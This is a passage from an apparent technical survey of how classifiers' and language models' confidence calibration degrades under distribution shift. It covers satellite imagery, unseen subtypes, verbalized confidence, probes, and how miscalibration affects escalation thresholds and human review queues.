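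The clean-data ranking was also almost useless for predicting which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE at level 3 was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Minderer and colleagues had found that the best-calibrated model families on ordinary photographs tended to stay ahead on shifted ones. The results may differ because the 16 encoders' clean ECEs all lay between 2.0% and 6.4%, so small differences decided the order.

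Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Temperature scaling**, tuned on 400 clean images, did nothing useful on average. At cloud level 3 the mean ECE of the satellite encoders went from 40.0% to 40.3%, and that of the photograph encoders from 24.1% to 25.1%.
- **Ensembles of five heads** gave uneven results. At level 5 they cut the ECE of one encoder, OLMo-Base, by 18 points but raised that of another, Prithvi, by almost 3. This is a weaker kind of ensemble than the one in the 2019 benchmark, because all five heads receive the same numbers from the same encoder and so share its errors.
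- **A Gaussian-process head**, which represents a range of possible functions instead of a single one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%, and cost more to train.

They also checked whether setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. The gain shrank to about zero as the shift became severe. Some of this decline was unavoidable, because at 34% accuracy even a perfect ranking, which would set aside only errors, would raise accuracy to just 38%. But low accuracy can't explain why the gain became slightly negative for a few encoders, meaning that the predictions set aside were right more often than the ones kept.

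These results come from artificial corruptions and unchanged encoders. Retraining the whole network for the task might give different ones.

### New subtypes of familiar classes

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studies a shift that, unlike cloud or blur, doesn't make images look wrong. A classifier might learn the class "animal" from birds and cats and then be given a clear photograph of a deer. "Animal" is still the right answer, but its training included no deer.

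Five kinds of network were trained from scratch on several sets of photographs and tested on unseen subtypes. On most of the sets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points, while confidence fell by only 7 to 16. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4. Its training data covered 3,427 species, so a new species was more likely to resemble a familiar one.

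To compare new subtypes with corruption, Su and colleagues adjusted the strength of each corruption until it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. Corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, and new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. Benchmarks based on corrupted images may therefore understate how overconfident a classifier becomes on clear images of something new.

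Discrimination also worsened, with AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 on every set except iNaturalist, where it fell by 0.05. Temperature scaling tuned on familiar subtypes only partly closed the calibration gap. Pretraining the network on ImageNet also reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

### Why shift sometimes lowers the ECE

The falling ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA looks like a contradiction of the other results. It mostly isn't one. Define the gap as average confidence minus accuracy, so that a positive gap means overconfidence. Then

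$$\text{gap after} = \text{gap before} + (\text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence})$$

In most of these experiments, accuracy falls further than confidence, so the term in brackets is positive and the gap rises under shift. A model that starts with a gap near zero becomes overconfident. If the gap starts out negative, it first moves towards zero, and the model's ECE can fall even as its accuracy drops.

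For example, Su and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt from scratch. On unseen subtypes in their largest dataset, its accuracy fell by 30.0 points and its confidence by 8.7, so the gap grew by 21.3 points. The first row below shows their measurement. The other two rows are hypothetical and assume that the shift changes the gap by the same amount whatever the starting point.

| Starting point | Gap before | Gap after |
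| --- | --- | --- |
| As measured | +4.1 | +25.4 |
| Underconfident by 15 points | −15.0 | +6.3 |
| The same underconfident model, recalibrated on familiar data | 0.0 | +21.3 |

The underconfident model appears to become better calibrated under shift. Recalibrating it beforehand removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. This would explain why recalibration made EVA worse on ImageNet-V2.

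Minderer and colleagues had already observed this in 2021. One of their model families, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on ordinary photographs and became better calibrated under corruption. It was the only family trained with label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets below 100%. After it was temperature-scaled on ordinary photographs, its ECE rose with corruption, as it did for every other family.

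Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, is a similar case in the satellite results. It had the highest ECE of the 16 encoders on clean images (6.4%) but the lowest at cloud level 3 (9%). Temperature scaling raised its ECE at that level by 6.9 points, as expected if Swin-Tiny started out underconfident. For Prithvi, temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 6.6 points at the same level, probably because Prithvi was overconfident from the start. The average effect of temperature scaling was near zero, but its effects on some encoders were sizeable, in both directions.

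Making a model deliberately underconfident is a poor defence, because any given offset is right for only one strength of shift. In the example above, a starting gap of −15 would cancel a shift that lowers accuracy by 15 points more than it lowers confidence. A milder shift would leave the model underconfident, and a stronger one would make it overconfident. A developer who doesn't know how strong the shift will be can't choose the right offset.

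## How far do language models' confidence signals degrade on unfamiliar tasks?

Unfamiliar tasks are harder to identify for a language model than for an image classifier. Developers train language models on much of the internet and rarely publish a full list of the training data, so outside researchers usually can't tell whether a test question was included. Even developers can lose track of what the data contains. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results.

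Researchers therefore use stand-ins for unfamiliarity: a new kind of task, a specialist subject, a language with little text online, or greater difficulty. None of these is quite the same as distribution shift. A hard question, for example, may closely resemble thousands in the training data. The evidence is also uneven. The GPT-4 report gives the model's accuracy on exam questions in Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, but not its calibration. Unfamiliarity is easier to test with probes, because researchers choose a probe's training data and can test it on something else.

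### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. A small change of format, replacing one option with "none of the above", made both its accuracy and its calibration worse.

For free-form answers, the researchers used two measures of confidence. For P(True), the model writes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true or false. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to "true". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers, of how likely it is to be right. To train the model to make this estimate, they sampled 30 answers to each training question and had it predict the share that were right.

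P(IK) and P(True) have different targets. If a model gets a question right on half of its attempts, the ideal P(IK) is 50%, but a good P(True) should be above 50% for the right answers and below 50% for the wrong ones. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls these targets capability calibration and response calibration. An escalation rule that judges a finished answer needs response calibration.

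The main test of transfer used two versions of P(IK), one trained only on trivia questions and the other on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
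| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version still ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was almost five times that of the version whose training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low confidence to almost everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50% confidence.

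Most of these calibration errors were underconfident, whereas image classifiers are typically overconfident. A system that relied on such a signal would escalate too often on new tasks. But the direction of the error changed with the training data. On GSM8K, the trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident, while the version trained on four tasks was overconfident, even though it ranked the questions better.

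Calibration can also deteriorate when the questions stay the same and the model changes. The GPT-4 report compares two versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, assigned answer letters probabilities that closely matched their chances of being right. Post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant, made this match significantly worse.

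Kadavath and colleagues had already seen poor calibration in Anthropic models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes probability towards the answers that earn the most reward. Temperature scaling with a single value, $T = 2.5$, largely corrected it on three different evaluations. This is encouraging, but they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could fix.

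Calibration also differed greatly between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### Stated confidence on very hard questions

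Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so much of the later work relies on verbalized confidence. The best-known figures come from a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark uses a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science proofs, also adopts:

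$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

The calibration error reported for *Humanity's Last Exam* is calculated from the same quantities as the ECE, but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The first eight models tested had errors between 73% and 89%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam, last updated in September 2026, six of the seven most accurate models have published calibration errors, ranging from 20% to 51%.

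Part of this improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that always states 100% confidence has an error of 100% minus its accuracy, and the last column of the table gives this error for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, early 2025 | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1, early 2025 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
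| o3, April 2025 | 20.3% | 34% | 80% |
| First on the 2026 leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| Second | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Third | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

The third model's calibration error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, but it is still almost as high as it would be if the model had stated 100% confidence in every answer. The improvement over GPT-4o therefore comes mostly from getting more answers right. The second model is almost as accurate as the third but has less than half the calibration error, so its stated confidence must be very different from the third model's.

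In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100, and its calibration error rose only from 34% to 36%. In theory, random confidence gives an error of about $\sqrt{1/12 + (0.5 - a)^2}$ for a model with accuracy $a$. This is about 29% for the leading 2026 models, though the paper's measured baselines were a few points below the formula. Of the six leading models with published errors, only one, with an error of 20%, does better than random confidence on this measure. The others' confidence may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

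The benchmark's question selection also makes models look overconfident. Questions reached human reviewers only if several leading models had failed them or, for multiple choice, had done no better than guessing. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If the benchmark keeps only the 300 it missed, the model's confidence on them is 70% and its accuracy is zero. A question with a wrong reference answer is also likely to pass the filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

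This selection affects the early models most, since they were close to the ones used for filtering. It should matter less for models from 2026, though they probably still share some of their predecessors' mistakes. The calibration errors are therefore more useful for comparing recent models with each other than for estimating overconfidence on ordinary hard questions.

Comparing easy and hard questions helps to separate general overconfidence from a poor response to difficulty. Han and colleagues also tested o3 on GSM8K, an easier set, where it was 96.7% accurate and its average confidence was 84%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 20.3% accurate and 55% confident. Its confidence therefore fell by 29 points while its accuracy fell by 76, which was far too little a response to the added difficulty. o3's confidence also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked it to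 explain its confidence, its average confidence on GSM8K rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, although it didn't provide the explanation.

The accuracy of a model's confidence estimate also depends on when it is asked for. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering. On mathematics, the average ECE fell from 29% before answering to 21% after, and the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Kale capped both right and wrong answers at 65% of each set, which probably raised the ECE by removing some questions that the models found easy.

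Some recent results are better. Of the 15 models tested in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the two best had Brier scores close to a human tester's (0.102 to 0.105) and were slightly underconfident on questions with unknowable answers. Five others did worse than guessing randomly with a constant 25% confidence.

Open mathematical conjectures come closer to being unfamiliar, because the model has no published solution to recall. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Six of these had already been solved by other people, and removing them and seven other unsuitable problems left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems (10.3%).

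The AUROC was 0.71, so higher stated chances tended to go with success. The model solved three of the eight problems with stated chances in the 80s and two of the 42 in the 50s. However, nine successes are too few to measure an AUROC precisely, and some of them were on linked problems with similar proofs. The model also chose the problems itself, and this kind of selection tends to favour problems whose difficulty the model has underestimated. We therefore can't infer from these results how it would have done on conjectures that someone else had picked.

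### Guessing instead of abstaining

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model declines to answer when it should. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures abstention more directly. It asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is

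$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 57%. In September, on an earlier version of the test with more easy questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

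Each model's rate covers a different set of questions, the ones that model failed. Fable 5.2 failed only about a fifth of the test, presumably the hardest questions. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' September results, at 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

An operator would also care about how many questions a model answers (coverage) and how often those answers are wrong (selective risk). Ignoring partial answers, Fable 5.2 answered about 91% of the questions and was wrong on about 13% of those. A hypothetical model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would answer only 52% of the questions but be wrong on about 4% of those.

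### Probes

Probes often do better than stated confidence on familiar data. Kale trained probes on the activations of five open models and tested them on other questions from the same datasets. On factual and logical questions, the best probes had an ECE 17 to 20 points lower than stated confidence and an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher. The gains were smaller on mathematics.

This advantage may not carry over to other tasks. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained probes on Llama2-7B, a small open model, each using one of three multiple-choice datasets. When tested on the same dataset they were trained on, the probes had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.52 (±0.02) when probes trained on SWAG, a test of common sense, were used on RACE, a test of reading comprehension, and vice versa. The ECE in these two cases was about 2%, lower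 than on the probes' own datasets. The probes had probably given almost every answer a similar confidence that happened to match the overall accuracy, so the low ECE doesn't show that they transferred well.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested transfer much more widely. Their framework, ProbeDrift, compares five training conditions for each test dataset, and they trained more than 2,000 probes. Three of the six main test datasets call for short answers to questions, and the other three call for longer text, with two using news summaries and one using answers to medical research questions. Each probe was trained on 1,800 examples.

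Each method's score is its prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. Like the AUROC, the ratio measures only ranking, so these results don't show how well calibrated the probes were.

The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The shift is meant to grow from left to right.

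| Method | Same dataset | Many other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Short answers** | | | | | |
| Middle-layer probe (SAPLMA) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Top-layer probe (SAPLMA) | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention probe (Uhead, two layers) | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
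| Hybrid (HUQ-SATMD) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Long answers** | | | | | |
| Middle-layer probe (SAPLMA) | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Top-layer probe (SAPLMA) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention probe (Uhead, two layers) | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid (HUQ-SATMD) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
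| Sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Sequence probability is the probability that the model gives to its whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. It needs no training, so its score doesn't depend on the training condition. On short answers, it beat every probe under every shift except the hybrid trained on many other datasets, which scored 0.59 and itself uses sequence probability. On Gemma-2-9B, another small open model, sequence probability scored 0.64 and beat every probe under every shift. Even on familiar data, the best probes for Llama scored only 0.06 higher, so a developer who expects short answers and unfamiliar questions risks losing much more by using a probe than they could gain.

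On long answers, sequence probability was at chance level for Llama and slightly worse than chance for Gemma, probably because a long text's probability depends heavily on its length and wording, not just on whether its claims are right. Probes worked moderately well on familiar data but lost most of their value under shift, so none of the methods in the table was reliable on unfamiliar long answers.

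The size of the drop depends partly on the grading method. The scores above use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model graded the answers instead, the middle-layer probe kept more of its original score. It fell from 0.68 to between 0.31 and 0.55 on short answers, and from 0.33 to between 0.08 and 0.14 on long answers.

The activations can still contain information about the new answers despite this failure. Stacey and colleagues found that simple probes could still do well when they trained and tested them on each dataset separately. The relationship between the activations and correctness changes between datasets. Since the activations are the probe's inputs, this resembles concept shift.

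Tests on familiar data can easily miss the design choices that make a probe more robust. Averaged over both models, a probe that used the mean activation across the answer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 under shift, while one that used only the last token scored 0.57 and 0.20. The choice of layer mattered more. Middle-layer activations scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 under shift, while last-layer activations scored 0.52 and 0.06.

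Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts change several things at once, since a new task usually also differs in subject, difficulty and answer length. This may be why the middle-layer probe did better after training on several datasets from a different task than on one dataset from the same task. They also tested only small models. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) transferred better as models grew, so probes on larger models might degrade less.

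They also tried a combination that relies on the middle-layer probe for familiar inputs and moves towards sequence probability as inputs get further from the training data. On Llama's short answers, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and never fell below 0.57 under shift. On long answers, it scored between −0.01 and 0.03 under shift, because sequence probability was not a useful signal there.

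## What does miscalibration do to an escalation threshold?

### Deriving the threshold

To find the right threshold, let an escalation cost 1 unit, mostly for the human's time, and let a wrong action cost $R$ units. Right actions cost nothing, and for now the human is always right. If the system is right with probability $p$, acting alone costs $(1-p)R$ on average and escalating costs 1. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

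$$(1-p)R \le 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

The threshold is 75% if an error is as bad as 4 escalations, 90% if it is as bad as 10, and 99% if it is as bad as 100. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970 and Elkan in 2001. Higher stakes leave less room for calibration error. At $R = 100$, stating 99% confidence when the true probability is 97% triples the expected loss of not escalating, from 1 unit to 3.

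If the human is right only with probability $q$, the expected loss from escalating is $1 + (1-q)R$, and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) shows that the threshold becomes $q - 1/R$. With $R = 10$ and a human who is right 95% of the time, the system should act alone once its confidence reaches 85%, instead of 90%. The relevant $q$ is the human's accuracy on escalated cases, which may be harder than average for humans too. When the helper is another model, it can also struggle with the cases it is sent. JEV, a model that judges other models' answers, passes doubtful cases to GPT-6. On one benchmark, 15 of GPT-6's 24 errors were on the 75 items that JEV got wrong.

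### Constant overconfidence

Suppose a system is always overconfident by $m$, reporting $p + m$ when the true probability of success is $p$. It acts when $p + m \ge 1 - 1/R$, so the effective threshold on the true probability is $1 - 1/R - m$. With $R = 10$ and $m = 0.08$, the system acts on cases with only an 82% chance of success, where acting has an expected cost of 1.8 units. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. In their experiments, the direction of the bias varied by model and domain.

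The size of the loss depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. Write $\tau$ for the correct threshold, $1 - 1/R$. A case with a true probability $p$ just below $\tau$ costs $(1-p)R$ instead of 1, an excess of $R(\tau - p)$. If there are $f$ cases per unit of probability in this region, the total excess is

$$\int_{\tau - m}^{\tau} R(\tau - p)\, f \, dp = \tfrac{1}{2} R f m^2.$$

Doubling the bias therefore quadruples the loss. The table applies this to 1,000 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 50% and 100%, again with $R = 10$.

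| Bias in confidence | Cases the system acts on | Expected errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points too low | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 points too low | 100 | 2.5 | 925 |
| None | 200 | 10 | 900 |
| 5 points too high | 300 | 22.5 | 925 |
| 10 points too high | 400 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 20 points too high | 600 | 90 | 1,300 |

A small bias does the same harm in either direction, but a large one does more harm when the system is overconfident. At worst, an underconfident system escalates every case, for a loss of 1,000, while an overconfident one acts on every case, for a loss of 2,500. In this example, ten points of overconfidence are enough to cancel the whole benefit of autonomy.

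### Before and after a shift

Distribution shift rarely adds the same bias to every case. In most of the image experiments described earlier, accuracy fell much further than confidence, so the bias was far larger on the new data. The following example has the same costs as before, with $R = 10$ and 1,000 cases.

| | Before the shift | After the shift | Escalating everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
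| Cases the system acts on | 800 | 700 | 0 |
| Accuracy on those cases | 97% | 75% | – |
| Errors | 24 | 175 | 0 |
| Cost of errors | 240 | 1,750 | 0 |
| Cost of escalations | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total cost | 440 | 2,050 | 1,000 |

The escalation rule costs less than half as much as sending everything to humans before the shift, but about twice as much after it.

The escalation rate gives little warning of this, because it rises only from 20% to 30% while the number of errors rises sevenfold. A manager who sees 100 extra requests might reasonably conclude that the cases have become a bit harder and that the system is handling them properly.

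Selective risk is a better test. If the system acts on a share $C$ of cases and is wrong on a share $r$ of those, the average loss per case is $CrR + (1 - C)$. This is below 1, the loss from escalating everything, exactly when $r < 1/R$. Coverage changes the size of the difference from 1 but not its sign. At $R = 10$, autonomy lowers the average loss only if fewer than 10% of the system's actions are wrong.

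An operator can check this by having humans review a random sample of the cases the system handled alone. Suppose they review 20 cases and raise an alarm if at least three are wrong. This would catch the shift in the example 91% of the time, and before the shift it would raise a false alarm only 2% of the time.

In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) set thresholds for questions about images using 3,695 answers from one model, then applied them unchanged to o3's answers on five other datasets. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $c$ points, and a withheld one earned nothing. They compared two small models that predict whether an answer is right. One of them, SIEVES, also scores the image crops that the answering model provides as evidence, while the other was trained only on whether answers were correct.

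With $c = 2$, both methods had positive average scores across the five datasets. With $c = 10$, answering raises the expected score only if the error rate is below 9%. On VizWiz, which contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs, 19% of the answers that passed the simpler model's threshold were wrong. That model's average score over the five datasets was slightly negative, so withholding every answer would have scored higher. SIEVES averaged barely above zero, and at $c = 100$ both averages were negative. These averages rest on few answers, since at $c = 10$ neither method answered more than 2.5% of any dataset. The answering model also changed along with the data, so the new questions may not be the only cause of the low scores.

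Some thresholds still work after a shift. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the frames a model received from each video from 18 to 6. At the same threshold, selective risk was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, while coverage fell from 64% to 54%. With less evidence, the model became less confident and left more questions unanswered, which is how an escalation rule should behave. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers also kept risk broadly in line with the targets on another.

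But even a change in the mix of familiar cases can make a threshold fail. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds to keep the error rate within a set budget. When they moderately changed the proportions of the question groups, at least one group exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials.

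### Too many escalations

Confidence can also fall too far. Suppose a different shift leaves the system just as accurate but makes it so unsure that it acts on only 100 of the 1,000 cases. With three errors and 900 escalations, the total cost is 930. That is slightly less than the cost of escalating everything, but the calculation assumes that the 900th escalation costs no more than the first.

In practice, a team has limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models the humans as a queue. The queue stays stable only if

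$$\lambda r_{\text{esc}} < k\mu,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of cases per day, $r_{\text{esc}}$ the escalation rate, $k$ the number of reviewers and $\mu$ the number of cases each can review per day. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day and five reviewers can each handle 50. They can keep up with an escalation rate of 20%, or 200 cases a day. At 90%, the backlog grows by 650 cases a day, and after five days it amounts to 13 days of work. Even the modest rise to 30% in the previous example would overload this team, with a backlog that grows by 50 cases a day. Waymo's remote agents faced a sudden rise of this kind during the San Francisco power cut.

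Delays raise the cost of each escalation, which lowers the best threshold. If congestion doubles that cost to 2 units, a system with $R = 10$ should act alone once its confidence reaches 80%, instead of 90%. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly finds that people should review fewer AI outputs when reviewers' time is scarce, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of escalation as dependent on the state of the queue.

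However, lowering the threshold after a shift is risky. It helps if the system has become underconfident, but the queue also grew in the example where the system became badly overconfident, and a lower threshold would let through even more errors in that case. An operator who sees only a longer queue can't tell whether the system has become underconfident or overconfident.

Overloaded reviewers may also become less accurate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Escalating 64% of actions, the best rate, reduced this to 42%. The result follows from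 an assumed fatigue curve that was not fitted to data from real people, and the actions were deliberately hard to judge. If real reviewers tire in a similar way, escalating everything is not a dependable fallback, and its true cost in the example could be well above 1,000.

The same pair of environments can produce too many escalations or too few, depending on which one the developers used to set the threshold. *CHASE* (2026) used simulated data from two regimes, "intermittent" and "local", and set thresholds for 80% coverage. A threshold set on intermittent data gave 59% coverage on local data, while one set on local data gave 88% on intermittent data.

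### Misplaced thresholds and lost rankings

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. If confidence ranks the cases well, risk is low at low coverage and rises as the system accepts less certain cases. If confidence is useless, the curve is flat at the overall error rate. The curve depends only on how confidence orders the cases, and the threshold determines where on the curve the system operates.

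An escalation rule can therefore fail in two ways. The threshold may be in the wrong place on a good curve, or the curve itself may have become too high. The after-shift example, in which the system acted on 700 cases and got 175 wrong, is consistent with either:

| Ranking after the shift | Selective risk at 30% coverage | Selective risk at 70% coverage | Total cost at 30% coverage | Total cost at 70% coverage |
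| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still good | 3% | 25% | 790 | 2,050 |
| Lost | 25% | 25% | 1,450 | 2,050 |

If the ranking is still good, the 300 most confident cases contain only nine errors. Recalibration on labelled cases from the new setting would lower the confidence of the other 400 to about 59%, and the system would escalate them. If the ranking is lost, recalibration would lower the confidence of all 700 to 75%, and the system would escalate all of them, avoiding the loss but handling no cases autonomously. No threshold can make autonomy worthwhile unless the risk-coverage curve drops below $1/R$ somewhere.

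*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) shows how a risk-coverage curve can worsen as shift grows. The task is to pick out names in financial text, and selective risk is the share of accepted sentences that contain an error. On familiar text, accepting only the most trusted 40% of sentences cut the risk from 34% to below 2%. Under a near shift, accepting only a small share of sentences cut it from 59% to roughly 15–25%. That could be acceptable if an error were as bad as three escalations, but not if it were as bad as ten. Under a far shift, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence signal separated out a usefully large group of correct ones.

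Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system falls short of a perfect ranking, which would put every right answer above every wrong one. If overall accuracy is $a$ and coverage is $c$, a perfect ranking gives an accuracy of

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

on the accepted cases. The selective-classification gap is this figure minus the accuracy that the system actually achieves. To apply it to the 1,000-case example, suppose the system would have got half of the escalated cases right. Before the shift, overall accuracy is then 87.6%, so a perfect ranking would be 100% accurate at 80% coverage, and the gap is 3 points. After the shift, overall accuracy is 67.5%. A perfect ranking would be 96.4% accurate at 70% coverage, so the gap is 21 points.

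Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of several errors, which they group into five:

| Source of error | Meaning | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes noise | The input doesn't determine the right answer | Repeated labels, noise-robust training |
| Approximation | The model is worse than the best possible classifier | A more capable model |
| Ranking | The system accepts the wrong cases for its level of coverage | Confidence scores that reorder the cases |
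| Statistical noise | The labelled sample is finite | More labelled data |
| Optimization and shift | Training is imperfect or the data have changed | Adaptation to the new data |

The ranking error is the average chance of being right on the best possible set of cases minus the average chance on the set the system accepts. Any recalibration that preserves the order of the cases leaves this error and the whole gap unchanged.

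Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. For example, class scores of 4, 2 and 2 give a confidence of 79%, while scores of 4, 3 and −4 give 73%. At a temperature of 2, these become 58% and 62%, which reverses the order. The practical effect was small in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most.

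The gap widened as photographs were corrupted more severely, and when a cancer detector received tissue images from a different hospital. The decomposition doesn't show exactly how much of this widening came from worse ranking, because it gives only an upper limit and the errors overlap. For instance, ranking error measured on the new data already includes some of the damage done by the shift.

### Question answering under domain shift

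Miscalibration can itself disrupt the ranking of cases by confidence when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) showed this with a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. At a softmax confidence of 60%, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on questions from other datasets. If it should act only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, it should answer the SQuAD questions at that confidence and escalate the others. No adjustment based on confidence alone could separate them, because both kinds of question had the same score.

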